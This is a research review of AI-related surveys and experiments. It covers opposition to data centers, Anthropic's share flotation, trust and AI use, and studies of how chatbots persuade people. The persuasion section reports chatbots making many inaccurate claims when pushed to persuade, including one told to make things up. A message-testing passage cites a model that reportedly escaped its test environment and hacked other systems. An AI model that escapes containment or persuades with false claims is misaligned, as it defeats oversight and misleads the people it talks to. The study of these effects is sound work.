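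Missing data, by contrast, make the totals too low. Heatmap says only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so it considers its $260 billion total for the year an undercount. Carbon Direct filled some of these gaps by assuming a cost of $12 million per megawatt, or $1,750 per square foot where it knew only the building's size. It estimated $137 billion to $172 billion for the 46 projects, but its summary says "more than US$170 billion", which is near the top of that range.

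### Opposition or a shortage of power

Data center projects fail for many reasons, and protest is one of the easiest for outsiders to see. A developer that can't find a lender or a tenant may withdraw in the same month that residents crowd a public hearing to protest. A researcher reading the local news would learn about the hearing but probably not about the developer's trouble finding a lender or tenant.

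In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 data centers due to open in 2026 would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes. Up to 11 gigawatts of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline took unrealistic announcements too seriously. If so, many of these projects could never have opened on time, and their delays would be a poor measure of opposition.

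The power shortage will probably last. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centers could be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). Opposition can worsen the shortage by stopping power lines and gas plants, which can raise electricity bills and lead to more opposition.

An Oracle campus in New Mexico shows how hard it is to separate the causes of delay. The developers planned two gas-fired power systems, each designed to stay just under the pollution limit that triggers stricter rules. State regulators doubted that the limits were enforceable, received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026, Oracle dropped the turbines in favour of cleaner fuel cells, but these also needed gas, and the state had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. In May, federal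 regulators opened a full review of the pipeline. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029. Opponents slowed every step, but the campus couldn't have opened without gas even if nobody had opposed it.

Opposition can also contribute to a project's withdrawal when the developer gives another reason. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a developer in North Carolina that withdrew a 250-megawatt project and blamed changes to zoning rules. Residents had been protesting for months, and protests are one reason officials change zoning rules.

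Carbon Direct excluded projects that failed for lack of a grid connection or financing, even if residents had also objected. It included some projects where the developer gave a business reason but organised opposition seemed decisive. This rule is sensible, but applying it still requires judgment in each case. Data Center Watch warned in its first report that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

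### Who does the counting

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, describes its work as objective and nonpartisan. It sells detailed reports on the political risks that developers face. Heatmap sells market data on local conflicts, and Relae sells advice on climate and energy projects. All three have a commercial reason to make opposition look important. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to technology companies and investors, so it benefits when competing forecasts look wrong.

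None of this means that any of them invented projects, and Data Center Watch's first report included enough detail to reveal its weaknesses. The harder problem is that a tracker finds more opposition when it searches more. Data Center Watch's list of opposition groups grew from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, but its report on the second quarter listed only 843. Hundreds of groups may have formed that winter, but the tracker may also have found many that already existed.

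### Beside the big companies' budgets

The largest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI this year, according to Heatmap. That figure isn't directly comparable to the $260 billion of cancelled projects, which is their whole cost over several years. If developers had planned to spend the $260 billion evenly over five years, it would come to $52 billion a year, or 6.5% of the companies' spending this year. Some of the $260 billion would have come from smaller developers, and some will pay for data centers elsewhere.

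The big companies show no sign of cutting back. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) notes that in March, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft alone planned to spend a combined $650 billion. Figures from the property company CBRE show record construction in the first half of the year (Vincent, 2026), and in October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the same trend. However, most of these buildings were approved before the backlash, and CBRE now lists local approval, along with power and fibre-optic connections, as a limit on growth.

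Opposition may even raise the value of sites that already have approval. Only 1.4% of the capacity in CBRE's main markets was vacant. If refusals elsewhere make approved sites scarcer, the hypothetical project could be worth more than $250 million once approved. If it were worth $375 million, a 60% chance of approval would bring its expected value back to $175 million.

### Whether shareholders react

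Shareholders in an AI company could care about public opinion because hostile voters might bring stricter laws, customers might leave, and a shortage of data centers might limit what the company can sell. But a single project is too small to matter. If a company worth $2 trillion owned the hypothetical project, the project's fall from $175 million to $100 million would reduce the company's value by about 0.004%.

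A mention of local opposition in a publicly traded American company's official filings is weak evidence that its managers or shareholders are worried about it. These companies must describe the main risks to their business in the filings, and their lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because shareholders may sue over an omitted one.

Companies' statements to investors about late projects are more informative, but often vague. Core Scientific, which builds data centers for the cloud company CoreWeave, fell behind schedule at a site in Texas. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Core Scientific first cited permitting problems and design changes, then blamed weather and construction in a later quarterly filing. The permitting problems could have involved angry neighbours or just a missing form, and investors couldn't tell which from that wording.

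Outside analysts can sometimes see local trouble sooner. On 10 June, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the New Mexico campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects the campus to get power about two years later than that. If SemiAnalysis is right, shareholders who relied on Oracle's date underestimated how much permits, the pipeline and opposition would delay the project. Investors pay for such forecasts, so at least some of them care about delays, whatever the cause.

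Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then compare that with how it moved on the day of the news. The difference is called the abnormal return. Suppose a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of a bad poll and the share rises only 0.2%, the abnormal return is 0.2% − 1.2% = −1%. One such result could be chance, so the researcher needs many such days, all without other important news about the company.

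This method suits public opinion poorly because opinion changes over months, and investors may have adjusted long before a poll is published. A sudden decision that affects some companies more than others would be a better test. For example, a researcher could compare developers with large plans in New York to those with none on the day Governor Hochul paused permits. This comparison would still measure the reaction to a policy, and only indirectly the reaction to the public anger behind it.

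### Anthropic's flotation

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included well-known scientists. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day at an offer price of $83 and closed 17% higher, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

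The first-day rise doesn't show that investors are indifferent to whether the public thinks an AI company is dangerous. Nobody knows how the shares would have done without the statement, and they might have risen 25%. An event study can't estimate this, because a company on its first day of trading has no history to show how its shares normally move. Banks also tend to price new shares a little below what they expect buyers to pay, so a first-day rise is common.

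Investors probably learned little from the statement. One of its complaints was that Anthropic had dropped commitments to pause development unilaterally, which had already happened in February. The statement also came from experts and campaigners, so it didn't measure public opinion. An investor could agree with all of it and still buy the shares, because most of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who own no shares.

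The result also depends on which day's share price is used. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, according to Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. People could cite the fall as proof that the warning worked or the recovery as proof that it didn't, depending on whether they oppose or support Anthropic.

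## Evidence on who uses AI and who avoids it

Fear of AI doesn't seem to have stopped many people from using it so far. Americans used AI much more in 2026 than in 2024, although their opinion of it got worse. Daily users are about as likely as everyone else to say they are worried about AI. Users and non-users differ more in how useful they expect AI to be than in how much they expect it to harm jobs or privacy.

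### Why a worried person might still use AI

Much of the research on who uses AI and who avoids it builds on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why office workers accept or ignore new software. In this model, people are more likely to use a system the more they believe it would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and the more they believe using it would be free of effort (perceived ease of use). A system that seems easy to use also tends to seem more useful. In Davis's first study, people's use of a program correlated with its perceived usefulness at 0.63 and with its perceived ease of use at 0.45.

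When people began shopping online, researchers added trust to the technology acceptance model because buyers couldn't inspect a distant seller. In Paul Pavlou's 2003 version, trust makes people more willing to buy, partly by making the purchase seem less risky. Chatbot users face a similar problem, since they often can't check the answers or see what happens to their data.

An invented formula shows how the model applies to Ruth, the bookkeeper who fears AI but uses a chatbot every day. Suppose people rate usefulness, ease and risk from 0 to 10, and use a tool if their total is above 4:

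total = 0.5 × usefulness + 0.2 × ease − 0.3 × risk

Ruth rates her chatbot at 9 for usefulness, 8 for ease and 3 for risk, so her total is 4.5 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 5.2. If she learns that the company leaked its customers' files, she trusts it less and her risk rating rises to 9. Her total falls to 3.4, and she stops using the chatbot. The formula includes only the risk to Ruth from using the chatbot, so if she instead becomes more afraid that AI will cause mass unemployment, her total stays at 5.2.

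### How many people use AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% said they use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. The new wording probably leaves out some people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real increase may be larger.

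The National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by Rutgers researchers, shows a similar increase. In July 2026, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024 (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week.

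| Survey in 2026 | What counted as use | Any use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Ever uses chatbots | 49% | 24% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | 83% | 22% (almost every day) |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Has ever used AI tools | About 73% | Not given |
| Rainie and Anderson, May | Used a language model in the past week | 65% | Not given |
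| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | 79% | 16% (almost every day) |
| Rutgers, July | Has ever used a major AI tool | 72% | 27% |

Some of the differences come from definitions. A person who asks a smart speaker for the weather might count as having interacted with AI, but not as having used a chatbot. But definitions can't explain why more people used a language model in one week in May than said in February that they ever use chatbots. Use may have grown in those three months, but probably not by 16 points, so at least one figure is likely to be wrong.

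In September, Boudreau reported that a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day. That is too high to rely on, because it would be about twice the highest daily figure in the table. Navigator's October summary of its next survey mentioned weekly use instead, so the September summary may have confused weekly use with daily use.

Annenberg's surveys are an exception to the usual reports of rising AI use. The share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Most of the same people answered both times, and the fall is too large to be mainly sampling error. Summer holidays from work and school might explain part of it, but near-daily use also fell from 17% to 11% among people aged 65 and over, most of whom don't work. Some people may have changed their idea of what counts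 as AI. Use at work rose over roughly the same months, so the fall may not be the start of a wider decline.

### Worse opinions, more use

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, though, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Monthly figures also rise and fall. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that views of AI were 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

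Many frequent AI users worry about AI and want more regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users (those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month) said the government does too little to regulate it, not far below the 71% of non-users. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that the heaviest users want more regulation.

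Part of the explanation is that people in both Britain and the United States are less pessimistic about their own prospects than about society's. The British statistics office, ONS (2026), surveyed 3,510 people in June. The share who thought AI has more risks than benefits had risen from 25% to 38% in under two years. But 36% expected AI to benefit them personally, almost unchanged from 38% in late 2023. The share who disagreed that they would benefit rose from 14% to 27%, so some people did become more pessimistic for themselves.

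American users also tend to find chatbots helpful. In the Pew survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users feel more productive. But Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of language model users thought they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. These findings are consistent with the acceptance model, because a tool with drawbacks can still be worth using.

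### What users and non-users disagree about

If whether people use AI depends more on how useful they find it than on their fears for society, users and non-users should disagree most about what AI is good for. Annenberg's questions about AI's impact over the next ten years provide a rough test of this.

| Expected impact | Non-users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Good for medical research (spring) | 31% | 72% |
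| Good for education and skills | 14% | 44% |
| Bad for children's safety online | 66% | 55% |
| Bad for the accuracy of online news | 57% | 49% |
| Bad for jobs | 58% | 57% |
| Bad for privacy | 68% | 69% |

The gaps are 41 points on medical research and 30 on education, but only one point on jobs and privacy. Non-users were more likely to say they weren't sure, so the comparison isn't perfect. People may also have become optimistic about education because a chatbot helped them learn something, in which case using AI led to the optimism.

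It is unclear how much privacy concerns explain who avoids AI. Many non-users cite privacy as a reason, but heavy users expect AI to harm privacy about as often as non-users do. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked people who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, privacy for 54%, distrust of the answers for 45%, and not knowing how to use them for 29%.

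The acceptance model can reconcile these findings. Suppose Ruth's colleague Sam agrees with her about the chatbot's ease and risk but rates its usefulness at 6. His total is 3.0 + 1.6 − 0.9 = 3.7, so he doesn't use it. Without the risk, his total would be 4.6 and he would use it. Sam can truthfully say that privacy put him off, even though Ruth has the same worry. A company could win him over by protecting his data better or making the chatbot more useful to him.

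None of the five reasons Pew offered for not using chatbots was about harm to society. Someone who avoids them to protest data centers would have had to choose "not interested" or nothing, so the survey can't show how many people are boycotting AI on principle. Most non-users will probably be hard to persuade, since 67% said they were unlikely to start within a year.

Age complicates the link between attitudes and use. In the Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. But people under 30 are more likely than those over 50 to expect AI to harm society (48% vs. 37%). Comparing age groups would suggest that more use goes with more pessimism, even though individual users are more optimistic than non-users. This resembles the Simpson's paradox that Enns found in research on income and policy. Young people may use AI more because of school and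 office work, and fear it more because they have most of their careers ahead of them.

### Whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found a strong link between trust and use in a survey of 1,090 American adults in November 2025. Of those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* found a weaker link using a more demanding question, whether people trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions. Of all adults, 31% did, compared with 46% of users.

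NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a survey that measured trust only once can't show it. People who trust AI may be more willing to try it, and people who try it may find it more reliable than they expected. Those who have a bad experience may stop using it, leaving mostly satisfied people among the daily users. Education could also explain the link between trust and use, even if neither causes the other. In NORC's survey, graduates used AI more and trusted it more, perhaps because they have more office work that a chatbot can do well.

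Trends over time suggest that use can grow a lot without any growth in trust. In the Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, but the share who trust its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about a fifth. In the Rutgers surveys, use rose by 22 points while confidence that AI will act in the public interest stayed at 46%. Use might still build trust, with alarming news offsetting the effect. But if it does, it doesn't seem to do so by teaching people about the technology. Among daily users, 82% said they understand the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults, yet daily users correctly judged an average of 49% of 12 statements about it, compared with 48% for all adults.

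Comparing the political parties gives another weak test of whether this kind of trust affects use. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Yet about a third of each party's supporters were heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey, whereas Republicans should have been using AI noticeably more if this kind of trust mattered much. Apparently, people can doubt that AI serves the public and still trust it with their own tasks.

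The pattern extends beyond the United States. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published in 2025, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Both figures were higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, which fits the idea that trust encourages use. But in the 17 countries the researchers had also studied before ChatGPT's release, trust had fallen as use spread. Countries also differ in age structure, job markets and much else, so comparing them can't show that trust causes use.

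Randomised trials could test whether using AI makes people trust it or trusting it makes them use it. To test the first, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a free subscription and some training, then measure everyone's trust six months later. To test the second, they could tell a random half of a group how often a chatbot makes errors, then compare how much each half uses it. Until there are good trials of both kinds, companies have little evidence that an advertising campaign about trust will bring in customers.

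### When the employer decides

Many workers can't choose whether to use AI, although the acceptance model assumes they can. In the Rutgers survey, 68% of adults used AI for personal purposes. Among employed adults, 44% used it for work and 31% said their job requires it. So up to seven in ten people who use AI at work may have to, though many of them might use it anyway. Their use is weak evidence of their opinions, and their employer usually pays for the subscription.

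Use at work is growing more steadily than Annenberg's measure of overall use. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 13% of 23,717 American employees used AI daily at work in February and 28% used it at least a few times a week. By August, those figures were 16% and 32% in Gallup's workplace survey. Daily use was 44% in the technology industry but 8% to 17% in seven of the ten industries surveyed. That gap probably has more to do with the tasks workers do than with their views on the dangers of AI.

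Support from managers also seems to increase use. In organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption, but this is another correlation, and managers may be keener on AI in teams where it already works well. Only 26% of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

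Adopting AI at work may even increase fear of it. Kemp found that 23% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 18% of all employees. Another possible explanation for this difference is that industries with more automatable jobs adopt AI sooner. Either way, a firm's adoption of AI is poor evidence that its staff have become comfortable with it.

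### Hospitals, schools and public agencies

Patients, pupils and benefit claimants have even less choice, because an institution decides for them whether to use AI. They can object only if they know about the decision. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of adults said companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77% said schools should disclose when it evaluates students.

Many people who use AI don't want institutions to use it on them. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% said AI should have no role. More would accept AI as an assistant, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

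Quinnipiac University asked people to imagine that AI had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. One of the university's computer scientists attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. But wanting both can also be sensible, because a doctor may catch some of the AI's errors even if the AI is more accurate overall, and Quinnipiac didn't tell respondents that a second reading would cost anything.

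Experience with AI doesn't necessarily make people more willing to accept it in an institution. Kieslich and colleagues asked 488 Germans to read a story in which a tenant and a landlord consult AI about their rights, then go to court, where another AI proposes a settlement without a human judge. People who used generative AI more often weren't significantly more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, but people who considered AI fair were. A one-point increase on the five-point fairness scale was associated with about 0.3 points more acceptance, also on a five-point scale. All the factors in the statistical model together explained only about 11% of the differences in acceptance.

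In Britain, older people use AI less than younger people but are more willing to trust it with medical decisions. ONS found that 66% of people aged 70 and over hadn't knowingly used AI in the past year, compared with 20% of those aged 16 to 29. But 29% of the older group would trust it with medical diagnoses and treatment decisions, compared with 13% of the younger group. A hospital that expected patients with chatbot subscriptions to object less to medical AI could easily find the reverse.

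These surveys measure what people say they would accept, not whether their objections change what institutions buy. Objections clearly had an effect in Britain, where officials discarded grades set by an exam algorithm after students protested. But those students had already received their grades, and patients can't protest against software that ranks them for an operation if they never learn it was used.

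### Why supermarkets dropped modified food

Genetically modified food in Britain shows how quickly a product can disappear when a few companies decide for millions of people. In 1996, Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a cheap tomato purée, clearly labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes, and it sold well. A scientist's disputed claim that modified potatoes had harmed rats then helped set off a wave of alarmed news coverage. In 1999, the big supermarkets promised to remove modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and the purée soon disappeared from the shelves, so shoppers who had been happy to buy it no longer could.

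The supermarkets gave up little, because ordinary tomatoes and soya made much the same food at a similar price. Worried customers could also easily switch to a rival. Chatbots are different because most people get them directly from the companies that make them, so no shop can withdraw them. Users would also lose something they value, whereas few shoppers could taste the difference between the two kinds of purée. Schools are a closer comparison, because a board facing angry parents can cancel one contract and end thousands of pupils' use of a product, although parents can't change schools as easily as they change supermarkets.

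## Experiments on open persuasion

People change their views about AI when someone openly argues with them, but most of the measured changes are small, and the few that researchers followed up had mostly faded within months. Chatbots instructed to persuade have larger effects, at least on people paid to talk to them. Nearly all the chatbot experiments were about other political issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, so applying them to opinion about AI takes some guesswork.

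### A talk on extinction at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than other kinds of AI would.

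*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 audience members. Before and after the event, they estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

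Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

This is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its median estimate beforehand was about 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question. There was no control group, so the effect of Soares's talk can't be separated from the effect of thinking about the subject for an hour. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because the talk hadn't impressed them, the measured average rise is too high. Soares was also measuring the success of his own argument. Newcomers' estimates moved most, which is plausible because they had heard fewer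 of the arguments before, but the groups were small.

### Randomised messages about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from 2024, in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain were randomly assigned to read five headlines about extinction, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. Random assignment removed the need to control for other differences between the groups. The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

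Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. The experiments give this claim little support. After reading about extinction, people became slightly more worried about immediate harms in the first experiment, rated the impact of those harms somewhat lower in the second, and showed no reliable change in the third. But critics also worry about how journalists and legislators spend their time, which a survey of ordinary readers can't test.

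A text's argument seems to affect opinion more than the way it describes the technology. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), another before-and-after comparison, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they thought less well of AI's effect on society and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. The other 718 participants read neutral explainers, some of which described AI in human terms (how models "think") and some in mechanical ones, and this made little or no difference to their views.

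The loss of confidence in testing could be awkward for the many campaigners who want mandatory tests, because a text that frightens people about AI may also make them doubt that such tests would help.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on support for policy. Its experiment, run in late 2024, included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some saw a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician, and the rest saw none. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two.

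Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements slightly increased support for constraining big technology companies and for redistribution, by similar amounts.

The pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to act, either. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions about AI. The pessimistic statement didn't significantly change that share, and the other two statements lowered it by about 3 points. Only around 3% of the whole sample actually signed one.

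### Jobs, children or extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

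This is consistent with the headline experiments, because people can believe a danger is real without making it a priority, as many voters did in The Argument's poll. But a theme can also do well in a message test because people already cared about it. A campaign about jobs might also win support for retraining schemes rather than for controls on the most powerful systems.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that speakers start with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then mention catastrophe. This sequence appealed to conservative and liberal men and women. But dial tests record how people in a focus group react as they listen, so they show what an audience likes to hear, not whether it changes anyone's mind.

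Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would let China pull ahead, but good experiments on that argument seem scarce. The AI Policy Institute paired most of the policies in its June survey with the strongest objection to each. This design shows how many people support a policy despite the objection. To find out how many people the objection put off, a pollster would also have to ask a random group the same question without it.

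### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion by chatbots, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The effect is the difference in points between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

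GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Bigger models also tended to be more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training (the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text) were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

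The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. The leading companies' models gained only about 0.6 points. A campaign with little money could therefore build its own persuasive chatbot, and a company's safeguards on its own models wouldn't stop it.

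The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen and ask about their experiences as a canvasser would, were less effective than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

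But the extra claims were less reliable. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. At those rates, a person who heard 25 claims would hear about 16 accurate ones and nine or ten inaccurate ones, while a person who heard ten would hear about eight accurate ones and two inaccurate ones.

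The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, and not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

The researchers tailored some models by giving them a person's initial rating and the reasons for it, and others by using details such as age and party in training. Tailoring added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one, so a campaign could get most of the effect without collecting any personal data. The gain may have been small partly because every chatbot could already respond to whatever the person typed.

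### Chatbots against advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two experiments on 19,145 people. In the first, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised the share who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. Four chatbots that argued for the policy raised it by 20.3 points on average. The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had a similar effect.

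On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved 13.6% of people and a video advertisement about 5.9%. This comparison is weaker because the video failed to play, so Chen and colleagues adapted the advertisement's figure from an earlier study. Both comparisons involve unequal amounts of persuasion, since the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words and the video lasted at most a minute.

These experiments also cast doubt on the advice to use facts. Chen and colleagues tested the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little (20 points with it and 17 without), but it cut the effect of GPT-5 from 20 points to 11. Without it, GPT-5 was more likely to urge people to take concrete steps, such as calling a state representative, and people tended to change their views more in conversations with more of these suggestions.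 But the suggestions may not have caused the change, because people who were already being persuaded may have prompted them.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation, whereas the British researchers counted claims. A chatbot can make many claims without citing any sources. Newer models may also use plenty of facts without being told to.

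### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Skilled humans in conversation are harder for AI to out-persuade than advertisements, because they can respond to what people say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with AI models or humans. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

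| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to about 4 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

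So the AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write in the time available. That advantage may not extend to speech, which is too slow to deliver 300 words in a second. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they wrote to, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than either a debating champion or a chatbot.

In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that the effect extends beyond survey answers, although giving a few pence costs much less than a monthly donation.

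The participants could easily see that someone was arguing with them, but nobody told them whether it was a human or an AI. Telling them might not have changed much, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. Warnings may do more, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that they offer some protection. In one study, a random half of participants read a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. A second study also told some people what their chatbot was trying to do.

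### When persuading is informing

Suppose Ruth supports a bill on AI testing until a chatbot tells her that one clause exempts the largest company. She looks up the clause, finds that the chatbot is right, and turns against the bill. The chatbot's operator wanted that result, but this is persuasion without manipulation because the message worked by giving her a reason she could check and judge for herself. It would have been manipulation if the chatbot had invented the clause.

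A chatbot that gives Ruth 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is harder to judge. She might learn something, either by weighing each claim or by coming across the one argument that matters to her. But she might also stop checking and assume that a side with so many arguments must be right. In that case, the message has bypassed much of her judgement, even if every claim is true. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations using their 2026 data.

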